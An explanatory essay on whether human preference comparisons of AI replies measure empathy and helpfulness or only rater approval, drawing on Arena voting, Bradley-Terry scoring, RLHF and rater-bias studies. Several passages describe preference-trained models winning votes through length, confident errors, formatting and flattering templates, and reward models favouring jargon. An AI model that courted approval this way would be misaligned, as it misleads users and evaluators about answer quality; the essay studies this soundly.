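# Is Pleasing the Rater a Bias or the Quality Itself? Human Preference Comparisons of Empathy, Style and Helpfulness

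## What a preference comparison records, and two ways to read the result

A preference comparison is a test in which a person sees two responses to the same message and says which is better. Psychologists have used paired judgements for measurement since the 1920s. More recently, the method has become one of the main ways to judge large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use it to rank and train their models, and researchers use it to compare a model's writing with a person's. There is usually no answer key for checking votes on empathy, style or helpfulness, as there is for arithmetic, and people who work with these tests disagree about what the votes measure.

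Suppose a woman writes that her father died last week and that she keeps picking up the phone to call him. A person writes her a reply, and so does an AI. A hundred raters read both replies without knowing who wrote which, and 60 of them choose the AI's. (The raters here are strangers. The recipient, meaning the person whose problem the reply answers, has no vote, though in some studies rater and recipient are the same person.)

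Real experiments have produced wider margins than that. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4, and picked the reply that better addressed the experience. Participants who did not know who had written the replies picked the AI's 68% of the time, on average, when the human writers had been selected for their compassionate replies, and 74% of the time when the writers were crisis-line volunteers. Other laboratories have found much the same. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, in which 19 of 19 effect sizes and 13 of 15 studies favoured AI. Recipients can react the same way as onlookers.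 In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after AI replies (an average score of 5.43) than after replies from human experts (4.15). The dispute is therefore mostly about what this preference means.

### Better, or more pleasing

One way to read the 60 votes is that the AI wrote the better reply. Raters know roughly what comfort looks like, and most of them saw more of it in the AI's text. If so, the result supports the claim that AI surpasses people at empathy, at least in short written messages. The remaining questions are ordinary ones about sampling, such as whether the result would hold with other raters, other human writers and other kinds of grief.

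The other reading is that the AI wrote the more pleasing reply. In that case, the votes accurately record only approval, meaning the raters' favourable reaction. Perhaps the AI's reply was smooth and told her that everything she felt was valid, while the person's was a bit awkward and asked what her father had been like. To conclude that the AI's reply was more empathic, we would also have to assume that whatever pleases raters in a condolence makes it empathic. Without that assumption, the finding is that AI surpasses people at writing condolences that strangers like, which may be true and worth knowing but is a smaller claim.

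More raters would not show which reading is correct. With 100 votes, a 60% share has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true share could be barely above half. With 10,000 votes, the margin would shrink to about one point. But both readings predict the same 60% however many people vote, so telling them apart takes another kind of evidence. Some people deny that the two readings differ at all, because for a quality like empathy, being good and being well received may be the same thing.

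On either reading, the votes don't show whether the winning reply was good or how strongly raters preferred it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human judgements, points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. The AI's reply could therefore win 60 votes even if both replies were clumsy. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that they usually reduce these ratings to a plain win or loss before training on them. The total would then be the same whether sixty raters slightly preferred the AI's reply and forty found it repellent, or sixty found the other reply repellent and forty slightly preferred it.

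### From votes to scores

Most tests use more than one pair of answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, lets anyone type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one, declare a tie or call both bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. They turn these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength score.

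Call the strengths of two competitors *a* and *b*, both positive numbers. The formula gives the probability that the first beats the second as

P = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In the condolence example P is 0.6, which makes the AI's strength one and a half times the human's. Analysts usually work with the logarithms of the strengths. If *r* = ln *a* and *s* = ln *b*, the same formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r* − *s*)), or equivalently ln(P / (1 − P)) = *r* − *s*.

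The left side of the last equation is the log-odds of a win. For a 60% win rate, it is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The win rate depends only on the difference between the two scores, so we can set the human reply's score to 0 and the AI reply's to 0.405.

The scores become more useful when there is a third competitor. Say a second AI's reply beats the human's 70% of the time, a score gap of 0.847. The two AI replies have never been compared directly, but their scores differ by 0.442, so the formula predicts that the second would beat the first in about 61% of comparisons. With thousands of votes, no set of scores will fit the results for every pair exactly, so a computer searches for the set that makes the actual votes most probable.

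To give a sense of scale, the table applies the conversion to the average shares that Ovsyannikova and colleagues found, treating each as a win rate. In their labelled conditions, participants knew which reply came from the AI.

| Comparison | Share choosing the AI's reply | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Condolence example | 60% | 0.405 |
| Selected human writers, authorship hidden | 68% | 0.754 |
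| Selected human writers, authorship labelled | 57% | 0.282 |
| Crisis-line volunteers, authorship hidden | 74% | 1.046 |
| Crisis-line volunteers, authorship labelled | 62% | 0.490 |

A 60% win rate is modest. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas, found that the top model would beat the bottom one about 61% of the time and describes this as "limited practical distance". In Chiang and colleagues' early data, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo beat the much smaller Mistral 7B in 90% of their comparisons, a gap of about 2.2.

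The question put to the raters, not the formula, determines what the strength measures. Social scientists use the same calculation to place political advertisements on a scale of negativity. In the procedure that *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes, an annotator picks whichever of two texts better exemplifies the quality under study, regardless of which one they like. Chatbot Arena doesn't specify a quality to judge. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes partly because they could not expect so many different users to apply one grading standard, so each voter applies their own idea of "better". Analysts can also add terms to the formula. *DSArena* (2026) adds them for an answer's position on the screen and for features of the report it contains, and style control adds them for length and formatting in the hope of removing their effect from the scores.

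### A sum, a joke and a condolence

Whether raters' approval can differ from quality depends on which quality is being judged. For example, two answers might add 487 and 356. One shows tidy working and confidently gives 833, having dropped a carry. The other hesitantly suggests 843. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the first, their votes measure something other than correctness, because 843 is still right and anyone can check that without knowing how the raters voted.

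Now suppose 60 people out of 100 find the first of two jokes funnier. Saying that the second is still the funnier joke probably means only that some other audience would laugh at it more, such as people who know the subject or the same people on a better evening. The standard is still somebody's amusement. Lambert makes a similar contrast between a factual question about who is president and a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. He asks which poem is better and gives no answer.

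In psychology, a construct is the quality that a tester wants to measure, and the test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of personality traits, which psychologists cannot observe directly and so measure with noisy instruments such as survey questions. The construct for the sum is correctness, and approval is a poor proxy for it. It is doubtful whether approval of the joke is a proxy at all, since there may be no quality beyond the laughter for it to represent.

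Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of AI should debate separately whether a concept is properly defined and whether a test measures it as defined. Both questions arise for empathy, though only the second does for a person's height, and people often argue about both at once without noticing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that about 78% came with a definition of what they measured, and that nearly half of those definitions were contested.

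They recommend measuring the phenomenon and only the phenomenon, which means looking out for confounds, things other than the construct that affect the score and whose effect a reader can mistake for the construct's. In the sum, the confident tone is a confound. In the condolence, length could be one, because raters may take a long reply as a sign of effort. But length does not seem to explain the ratings in one of Gueorguieva and colleagues' samples. GPT-4 Turbo and the human writers both averaged 234 words, two other models wrote much less, and raters still found all three models more empathic than the people.

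Gueorguieva and colleagues propose instead that models have learned a well-liked template, which typically begins by paraphrasing what the person wrote and validating their feelings. Someone who thinks that empathy means attending to this particular woman and her father will call the template a confound, because a pattern that would suit any mourner is a rival explanation of the votes. Someone who thinks that empathy in a written reply is simply making a person feel understood will say that the template is how the model does this, and that removing its effect from the score would remove some of the empathy.

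The same disagreement arises over information outside the text. In the table above, labelling each reply's author cut the AI's lead by roughly half or more, although the replies came from the same pool. The label is a confound if the votes measure the quality of the words, but it is relevant information if a grieving person cares whether anybody on the other end cares. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a related effect among people who held the conversations themselves. The AI's advantage over human partners came mainly from participants who had said beforehand that they wanted an AI. Yet when the researchers had a language model code the AI's messages for empathy, they found no significant difference between participants who had got the partner they chose and those who hadn't. If the coding is reliable, this is decent evidence that approval can change while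 the words stay equally empathic, though it leaves open whether the words themselves contained empathy.

### Why a model trained on preferences tends to win them

Preference training, commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model so that it produces responses people prefer. Lambert describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests by showing it examples of questions with good answers. They then collect preference comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number for each response. This training also uses the Bradley-Terry formula. For every pair, it raises the chosen response's number relative to the rejected one's by minimising −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the rater's actual vote. (A reward model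 that matched the condolence votes exactly would score the AI's reply 0.405 above the human's.) In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning procedure makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model has then been corrected at length towards whatever raters vote for, and the person who wrote to the bereaved woman has not, so it would be surprising if the model did not do well when raters vote again.

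This expectation holds on both readings of the 60 votes. Training on the votes has made the model better at condolence if raters recognise good condolences, or more pleasing if they reward what pleases them. Lambert illustrates the style that such training affects with an example close to the disputed case, a blunt reply and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation. For sums, many developers now reward a model for answers that a program has checked. No program can check a condolence in that way, so training a model to write condolences relies on votes or on a model of votes.

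The reward model adds its own error because it only approximates raters' preferences, which may themselves only approximate quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models and found that their preferences differed systematically from people's, favouring jargon and vague statements more strongly. A more general worry, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or systems optimise for it.

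### Three positions

On the confound view, approval is a bias that affects the score but is separate from quality, and testers should remove it as far as they can. On the construct view, approval is the quality that a test of empathy, style or helpfulness measures, so there is no truer score for it to distort. On the conditional view, approval is evidence of quality only under stated conditions, which may concern who votes, what they can judge, and whether the model was trained to win their votes.

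## The case that approval is a bias to be removed

People who hold the confound view judge a preference test as they would any other measuring instrument. If a kitchen scale reads ten grams heavy whenever the room is warm, the cook corrects for the temperature, and it is no defence of the scale that it makes the same error every time. Applied to votes, the argument has four steps:

1. A score for a quality should vary only with that quality.
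2. Votes vary with the quality, but they also vary with length, confidence, formatting and flattery.
3. Two responses of equal merit can therefore end up with different scores, and a worse response can beat a better one.
4. Testers should work out how much of the score comes from those other features and take that part out.

Psychologists who study testing call the unwanted part of the variation in test scores construct-irrelevant variance. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes it as reliable variation that comes from something other than what the test is meant to measure. For instance, poor readers who know their history lose marks on a history exam written in difficult prose. Stray clues in a question can also let people answer correctly without the knowledge. On the confound view, a model that has learned to write long, confident answers is like a pupil who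 has noticed that the longest option is usually correct.

The word "reliable" matters because random carelessness among raters averages out over many votes, but a shared taste for long answers doesn't. Messick also rejects the idea that a test score defines the construct. He doesn't limit these points to exams with answer keys, since his examples of what a score may describe include the quality of artistic products.

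The condolence example shows what is at stake. The AI's reply led by 0.405 on the log-odds scale. Split each reply's score into its merit, *m*, and whatever else wins votes, *b*:

0.405 = (*m*_AI − *m*_human) + (*b*_AI − *b*_human).

Suppose the AI's smoother style was worth 0.6. The difference in merit is then −0.195, so on merit alone the person's reply would have won about 55% of the votes, and the test result would be wrong. But the votes give only the total, 0.405. A tester needs another source of information about merit or the extras to split that total, and the confound view is only as reliable as that source.

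### Errors that raters missed or forgave

For facts, the source is easy to find, because somebody can look them up. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write some responses "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the responses for errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 themselves. (The models are long out of date, but the weakness that the study exposed was in the readers.)

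The crowd workers reported factual errors 2.2% of the time in the assertive responses and 7.1% of the time in the cautious ones. For the researchers, the figures were 24.6% and 12.5%. The researchers reported errors about twice as often in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones, while the crowd reported them less than a third as often. The researchers' sample had only about sixty responses in each of five styles, so the comparison between styles is rough, but the gap between the crowd and the researchers is far too wide for the small sample to explain.

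Marking errors and voting are different tasks, but their results seem to be related. A separate group of raters scored the responses for overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues concede that the causation could run either way, since good answers may simply sound more assured. They also paired some requests with a response that the same model had written to a different request. Raters rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though switching the request doesn't introduce either error. Apparently a bad overall impression affected how raters marked specific errors.

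*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used answers with deliberate errors. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long. Some were correct, some contained invented facts and some contained a language learner's mistakes. For a question about dealing with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The judges were 377 crowd workers and 20 better-educated annotators, whom Wu and Aji call experts although they did not specialize in the subjects of the questions.

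Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale, so the ratings convert back into expected win rates.

| First answer against second | Crowd choosing the first | Experts choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Long with major errors, against short and correct | 58% | 31% |
| Long with major errors, against long with bad grammar | 51% | 22% |
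| Long and correct, against long with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Long and correct, against short and correct | 67% | 68% |

The top row is the strongest evidence for the confound view. The crowd leaned towards a long answer full of falsehoods over a short true one, while the experts preferred the short one. Wu and Aji's other headline finding, that raters forgive false facts more readily than bad grammar, has little support in this comparison, because 51% is hardly a preference. The experts' figures are also rough, since they judged only 200 pairs in all. The bottom row fits the confound view less well. When both answers were correct, the experts favoured the longer one as much as the crowd did. Wu and Aji count this as a bias, but a hundred words of sound advice about stress may well be more useful than fifty.

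"Style Over Substance" tried to remove the bias by asking for separate votes on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This helped when GPT-4 was the judge, but crowd raters still scored short answers with major errors about as accurate as short correct ones (Elo ratings of 955 and 963). Asking raters to set style aside does little if they aren't checking the facts.

Raters may do better when someone does part of the checking for them. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared a reliable answer with an unreliable one, both from systems that look up documents before writing. Unaided, they picked the reliable answer as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 cases. When given explanations, such as where the information came from, they picked it in 165. Both sets of judgements came from the same kind of rater, so this is decent evidence that the unaided judgements reflected something those raters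 would not stand by.

The most quoted attack on public voting, by Surge AI, is less careful. The company reread 500 votes from Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter chose an answer claiming that a nine-inch round cake pan is the same size as a nine-by-thirteen-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Surge AI blames voters who skim for two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis, and it dismisses Arena's statistical correction for style as an attempt to rescue bad data.

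Surge sells expert annotation, so it stands to gain if developers stop trusting free public votes. That doesn't make the 52% figure false, but it measures disagreement between judges and doesn't establish which judge is wrong. It is also hard to tell whether 52% is high. Two people choosing a winner by coin toss would disagree half the time, and more often if they could also pick at random from "tie" and "both bad", as Arena's voters can. Surge doesn't explain who did the rereading, whether they knew how the public had voted or how they treated ties. Anyone can confirm Surge's judgment about the cake pan with a ruler, but if many of the 500 votes were about birthday poems, the 52% would partly reflect differences in taste.

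### Beyond facts

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts, partly by design. Hosking and colleagues built their list of errors from earlier work on why people prefer some answers, but left out reasons they considered "overly subjective", such as ease of understanding. Wu and Aji dropped writing and role-play questions from their set because people's judgements of them are subjective. Both choices make sense for counting mistakes, but they exclude the cases in dispute here. A fact check supplies *m* in the equation above, and the rest of the score can be counted as *b*, but nobody has an *m* for the condolence.

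Raters favour longer answers well beyond factual questions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings from 1,396 people who had talked with AI models about their values, about controversial subjects or about anything they liked. Among answers to the same request, those one standard deviation longer than average scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Answers that used lists and headings one standard deviation more than average scored about 1.9 points higher. Before the conversations, participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, but the survey did not ask about length.

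Raters seem so far to have a bias they don't know about, but some of them rewarded length because they wanted it. Chen and colleagues also read what the participants wrote afterwards. People who asked for longer answers in their other conversations gave length more weight in their ratings, and people who asked for shorter ones gave it less. It is hard to call a feature irrelevant to helpfulness when the user has asked for more of it.

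*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents of excellent, good or intermediate quality, and practising lawyers compared them. The better documents were nearly always longer, so the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document in a pair to be longer than the excellent one, then showed the new pair to the same lawyers. Over 300 such comparisons, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

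Yang and colleagues offer a simple way to divide the original lead. Let *Q* be the advantage from everything except length and *L* the advantage from being longer. Then

0.703 = 0.5 + *Q* + *L* and 0.437 = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*,

which gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. On this reckoning, about two-thirds of the excellent document's lead was associated with its length. The range of uncertainty is wide, from a little under half to nearly all of it.

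Someone who holds the confound view will treat *L* as the bias. Yang and colleagues do not, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of the awkward cases that a client pays a lawyer to consider. Length would then be a mediator through which thoroughness wins votes, and subtracting it would remove part of the merit. The experiment changed length on purpose but could not change it alone, and the rewriting may also have improved the weaker documents.

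### What could stand in for an answer key

To extend the argument to empathy or style, a defender has to say what merit is, or at least how to detect it without counting votes. One option is to appoint experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,168 votes from clinicians who also scored both answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less accurate in only 2.1% of votes. In 39%, they had scored the chosen answer as no more accurate than the other. Elhassan and colleagues count these as votes without a safety signal, but a clinician who finds two answers equally accurate has to choose for some other reason.

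They also report that "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But an answer about a drug is worse if it is incomplete or the reader can't follow it. The study would need to show that these features are superficial, but it only labels them that way. The low rate of contradiction also calls for some caution, because the same clinician gave both the vote and the scores, and the stray responses in Hosking and colleagues' study suggest how easily one judgement influences another.

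For the condolence, the expert might be a grief counsellor. But the counsellor's preference for one of the two replies is also a favourable reaction, from somebody with more training. The defender still has to explain why the counsellor's reaction should outrank that of the woman whose father died.

Another option is to measure the effects of a reply. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged whether claims were true with the help of AI advice in several rhetorical styles. The style they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, and the style that improved it most ranked only in the middle of their preferences. Accuracy is a good test of this advice because the advice was meant to help people reach the right answer. The purpose of a condolence is less clear. A tester could ask the woman a week later whether the reply had helped, but her answer would still be a form of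 approval, though a better-informed one. The tester could instead count how often she had called a friend. That would measure a benefit, but a deeply empathic letter may have no effect on what its reader does that week.

A defender can also define merit outright, for example by saying that empathy in a written reply means working out what this particular person feels and responding to it. By that definition, a reply that treats her reaching for the phone as mere forgetfulness fails, however many strangers like it, and smooth phrasing is irrelevant. This is probably the defender's best option, but others can then dispute the definition. Messick himself calls the question of what is irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to "mathematical power", the broader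 ability that American mathematics teachers had written into their standards. Warm phrasing in a condolence could also be relevant or irrelevant, depending on how empathy is defined.

Human approval can also be the standard used to identify bias, rather than the bias to be removed. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that uses simulated data, covers AI graders that score language learners' requests for appropriateness. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the AI scores. The tutorial treats only the AI's additional correlation with length as construct-irrelevant, because the phrases that make a request more appropriate also make it longer.

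Economists have worked for decades without any such standard, for instance when they ask people what cleaner water is worth to them. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) describes how economists check that the answers at least make sense: demand should fall as the price rises, and people should offer more for a larger improvement. A similar check on raters would test whether they prefer a reply about the woman's father to an irrelevant one about a dog. But Alexander and Kling stress that passing such tests shows only that answers are coherent, not that they are correct. Raters who always preferred the smoother of two relevant replies would pass, even when the other reply was better.

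### Equal in merit

The bias argument assumes that two responses can be equal in merit and still score differently, which is harder to show for empathy than for arithmetic. In arithmetic, a tester can write the same answer, 843, once hesitantly and once confidently. But a tester who calls two condolence messages equal in merit, even though mourners find one more comforting, has already assumed that merit is separate from reception, which the construct view denies.

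The defender can reply without appealing to an outside standard. A tester could add a sentence to a condolence telling the woman what a wonderful daughter she is. If the condolence then wins a larger share of the votes, the tester can ask the raters whether the compliment made it more empathic. If most of them say no, the raters' own judgment justifies removing the compliment's effect from the score. This method would probably catch crude flattery, but it would not catch a gentler tone if the raters insisted, on reflection, that the gentleness was what made the reply empathic.

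Some influences on raters are confounds on any view. The experts in Wu and Aji's study tended to favour whichever answer came second, but an answer's position doesn't change its text and so can't change its merit. LMArena, as Arena called itself for a time, describes human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex", yet it hides the models' names to reduce bias. The dispute begins with changes to the wording, which a reader can reasonably count as part of an answer's merit.

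## The case that approval is the quality being measured

People who hold the construct view think that mourners' reactions are at least a large part of what makes a reply comforting, so looking for merit behind the votes misunderstands what kind of quality comfort is. The sum would still come to 843 if everybody disliked the answer, but a condolence can't be comforting if it could never comfort anyone.

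Philosophers call such a quality response-dependent, a term that Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. The usual example is colour. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives the basic formula that a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A tomato in a dark cupboard is therefore red although nobody can see it, and a white wall under a red lamp is still white. Redness depends on how things look to people, but people can get a colour wrong.

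The formula alone doesn't separate colour from shape, because square things also look square under normal conditions. In *Response-Dependence*, Yates (2008) explains the difference by whether the fact or the judgement comes first. People's judgement that a tile is square reflects a fact that held anyway, whereas their judgements of red can help determine which things are red. Plato raised the same question about piety when he asked whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. On the construct view, the AI's reply is comforting because it would comfort people, and there is no earlier fact for them to detect.

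Yates also requires that "normal conditions" be described independently of whether people judge the quality correctly in them. If normal conditions for shape meant "conditions in which people judge shape correctly", square things would look square under normal conditions by definition, and any quality could pass as response-dependent in the same way. So anyone who defines a comforting reply as one that would comfort mourners under normal conditions has to specify those conditions without relying on the mourners' judging correctly, for instance by saying who the mourners are and what they know.

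### What funny things have in common

The best argument that approval can be the quality itself comes from humour. *Response-Dependent Responsibility* (Shoemaker, 2017) lists things people find funny, including Laurel and Hardy failing to get a piano upstairs, Swift's *A Modest Proposal* and a ketchup bottle that makes a farting noise. Theorists have looked for a property that these things share, such as incongruity or the harmless breaking of a norm. But an incongruous Dalí painting may only baffle people, and going to bed without flossing harmlessly breaks a norm without amusing anyone.

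Shoemaker gives the example of a man who shaves his head while his partner is away. She would be surprised if he shaved all of it, but if he shaved only the front half, the surprise would also be funny. Shoemaker can describe what the half-shave adds only by calling it amusing, and he concludes that funny things are simply those that merit amusement.

A similar argument applies to the condolence. A reply may paraphrase what the woman wrote, validate her feelings and ask about her father, and still fail to comfort her. If comforting replies have nothing in common except that they comfort people, there is no separate merit score (the *m* of the confound view) for a tester to look for. This argument rests on the failure of other theories so far, and Shoemaker calls his own version modest. It also works better for comfort than for empathy, because a defender of the confound view can plausibly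 define empathy without mentioning anyone's reaction.

### Scores made of opinions

For decades, engineers have measured quality by asking an audience. To find out how good a synthetic voice sounds, they have listeners rate clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, covers such tests in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), a standard still in force. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, advise reviewers to expect a listening test in most papers because human listeners are typically the end users. They also object to presenting a computer's prediction of the score as an opinion score, since the prediction isn't anyone's opinion.

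Engineers don't accept all listener ratings, however. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a protocol for testing synthetic speech in Pashto, requires native speakers, repeats some clips to check each listener's consistency, and treats results from fewer than 16 listeners as preliminary. Under the protocol, researchers should also report scores as unreliable if Krippendorff's alpha is below 0.5. Alpha measures agreement among raters, and equals 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) covers a method in which listeners rate several versions of a clip together. The researchers drop anyone who fails basic checks on more than 20% of the questions in a block.

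The rule about agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that quality is whatever each listener reports, because disagreement would then be a finding about the voice rather than a fault in the test. Engineers seem to assume that listeners share a response, which each reports imperfectly. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a listener may rate speech as more natural because they like the speaker, and call this a confounding factor. So even in a field that relies on opinion, researchers distinguish finding a voice natural from liking it.

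Scores also depend on what else is in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with 187 sources of speech, mostly synthetic, that listeners had already rated together. New listeners then rated only the best half, the best quarter and so on, down to the top 11. Some sources scored much lower when the worse ones were removed, and one fell by 1.28 points. Nobody had given any of the top 11 a 1 in the original test, but many listeners did when they heard only those 11. These listeners still gave high marks more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the same effect partly explains why published scores for the speech system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 3.01 in 2022, though those tests differed in many other ways.

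Telecommunications engineers went further and wrote the user's reaction into a definition. Their older term, "quality of service", covers technical matters such as delay and lost data. Timmerer and Hoßfeld's *O QoE, Where Art Thou?* recounts that the ITU defined "quality of experience" in 2007 as the overall acceptability of a service as the user perceives it, then changed this in 2016 to "the degree of delight or annoyance of the user". A longer version from Qualinet, a European research network, adds that the delight or annoyance comes from the fulfilment of the user's expectations, given their personality and current state. Under the 2016 definition, a technically perfect video call still has poor quality of experience if it annoys its user.

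The definition doesn't fix a scale, and engineers often use opinion scores. But *An application guide for the concept of QoE*, the abstract of an ITU talk, counts an assessment as comprehensive only if it covers many of the known influences on the experience. It also describes companies' practice of selling purely objective measurements as QoE as a problem that conflicts with the definition.

This precedent gives the construct view only limited support, because the ITU was defining a technical term. It could make quality of experience depend on the user, and it kept a separate term, quality of service, for the state of the line. "Empathic" and "helpful" are ordinary words, and a committee can't change what they mean. A tester could define a new term, as the ITU did, and report a score for "comfort to readers", but that score wouldn't show whether the reply was empathic.

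### Asking the patient

Medicine has a closer parallel to the condolence. After a consultation, patients fill in the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which has ten questions, such as how good the doctor was at making them feel at ease. Each answer scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The scorer adds up the answers and can replace up to two missing ones with the average of the others (University of Edinburgh, 2024). The score doesn't depend on an outside observer's view of whether the doctor understood the patient.

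Mercer and colleagues (2004), in *The consultation and relational empathy (CARE) measure*, tested the questions in 43 interviews with patients from richer and poorer areas. Scores on the first version bunched near the top, so the team revised it. The final version had correlations of 0.85 and 0.84 with two older empathy scales. This is good evidence that the three scales measure much the same thing, but not that they measure empathy. Mercer and colleagues conclude that CARE measures "patients' perceptions of relational empathy", wording that allows for those perceptions to be mistaken.

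Researchers also recheck the measure when they use it in a new context. Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) did so for nurses in *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*, although doctors already used it widely. The review *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?* included only validated translations.

One patient's score says little about a doctor in general. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability* analysed ratings of nine Japanese doctors by 252 patients and found that it took about 38 patients per doctor to reach a reliability of 0.8. At that level, 80% of the variation in doctors' average scores reflects real differences between them. The standard formula for the reliability *R* of an average of *k* ratings is

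*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the reliability of a single rating. With *R* = 0.8 and *k* = 38, *r* is about 0.095. In other words, less than a tenth of the variation in individual patients' scores comes from differences between doctors. The rest needn't be error, because a doctor may be attentive to one patient and curt with the next. A patient's score may describe one consultation well and still be a poor guide to the doctor. In the same way, a vote on one condolence may be a fair report of a reaction and weak evidence about AI's empathy in general.

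CARE also differs from a preference comparison in who answers: the patient received the care, whereas the hundred raters of the condolence are onlookers. Its questions are also specific. *Effect of facemasks on empathy and relational continuity*, a randomised trial, used CARE as its main outcome and recorded patients' overall satisfaction separately. It therefore relied on patients' judgments of empathy without assuming that a satisfied patient had met an empathic doctor. A vote for the "better" reply is closer to the satisfaction score than to CARE.

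### Style as value

Some people who train language models also support the construct view. Lambert argues that style is bound up with the information itself, in response to critics who have dismissed preference training as "just style transfer", meaning that it changes only how a model presents information. Lambert adds that readers value style so much that a retelling of familiar material, such as the popular history *Sapiens*, can become a bestseller. A numbered list and a dense paragraph may contain the same instructions for resetting a router, but the list is more helpful to someone following them step by step.

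Lambert also argues that if preference training simply makes models more fun, "that is delivered value". He first made this argument in *How RLHF works, part 2*, a post on his newsletter, Interconnects. Meta's Llama 3 models did very well on Arena, and he reports that people attributed this to their more fun personality. In the textbook, he adds that the models were more succinct than others of their time, which suggests that they didn't win by padding their answers.

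This is a reasonable argument that fun matters, but it doesn't show that a more fun answer is more helpful. Lambert doesn't count every win as value either. He criticises developers who took "chattiness" (long, heavily formatted answers) too far and gained on leaderboards judged by a language model, without similar gains on Arena. He also says long answers can feel more thorough to people evaluating them quickly. But he approves of Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer in a way he thinks helped the raters. To distinguish Starling's long answers from chattiness, he needs an idea of help that goes beyond winning the vote.

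### Feeling heard

For empathy, the best-known statement of the case is *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom (2024). The four had previously disagreed about whether empathy is good at all. They agree that people benefit from feeling that someone understands and cares about them, and they argue that AI could give more people that feeling. AI doesn't tire, and in their informal trials ChatGPT didn't favour one group over another. They decline to debate whether AI can have empathy, and write of "expressions of empathy" throughout.

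This makes their claim narrower than the construct view. They argue that the recipient's feeling is what matters for human welfare, which could be true even if empathy itself were something else. They treat whether recipients feel heard as the more central question, because a highly skilled expression of empathy could still leave its recipient feeling unheard. Their argument also gives little support to anyone who relies on strangers' votes.

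In a later essay, *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron respond to the psychologist M. J. Crockett, who had called contests between AI and human empathy rigged. They argue that dismissing AI's support also dismisses the experiences of the people it helps. A reader commented below the essay that anyone rating two passages for empathy is only assessing "the virtuosity of a certain kind of performance". Someone who holds the construct view could agree and reply that a test of written condolences only ever measured such performance, but they would then have to state the headline result as AI giving the better performance.

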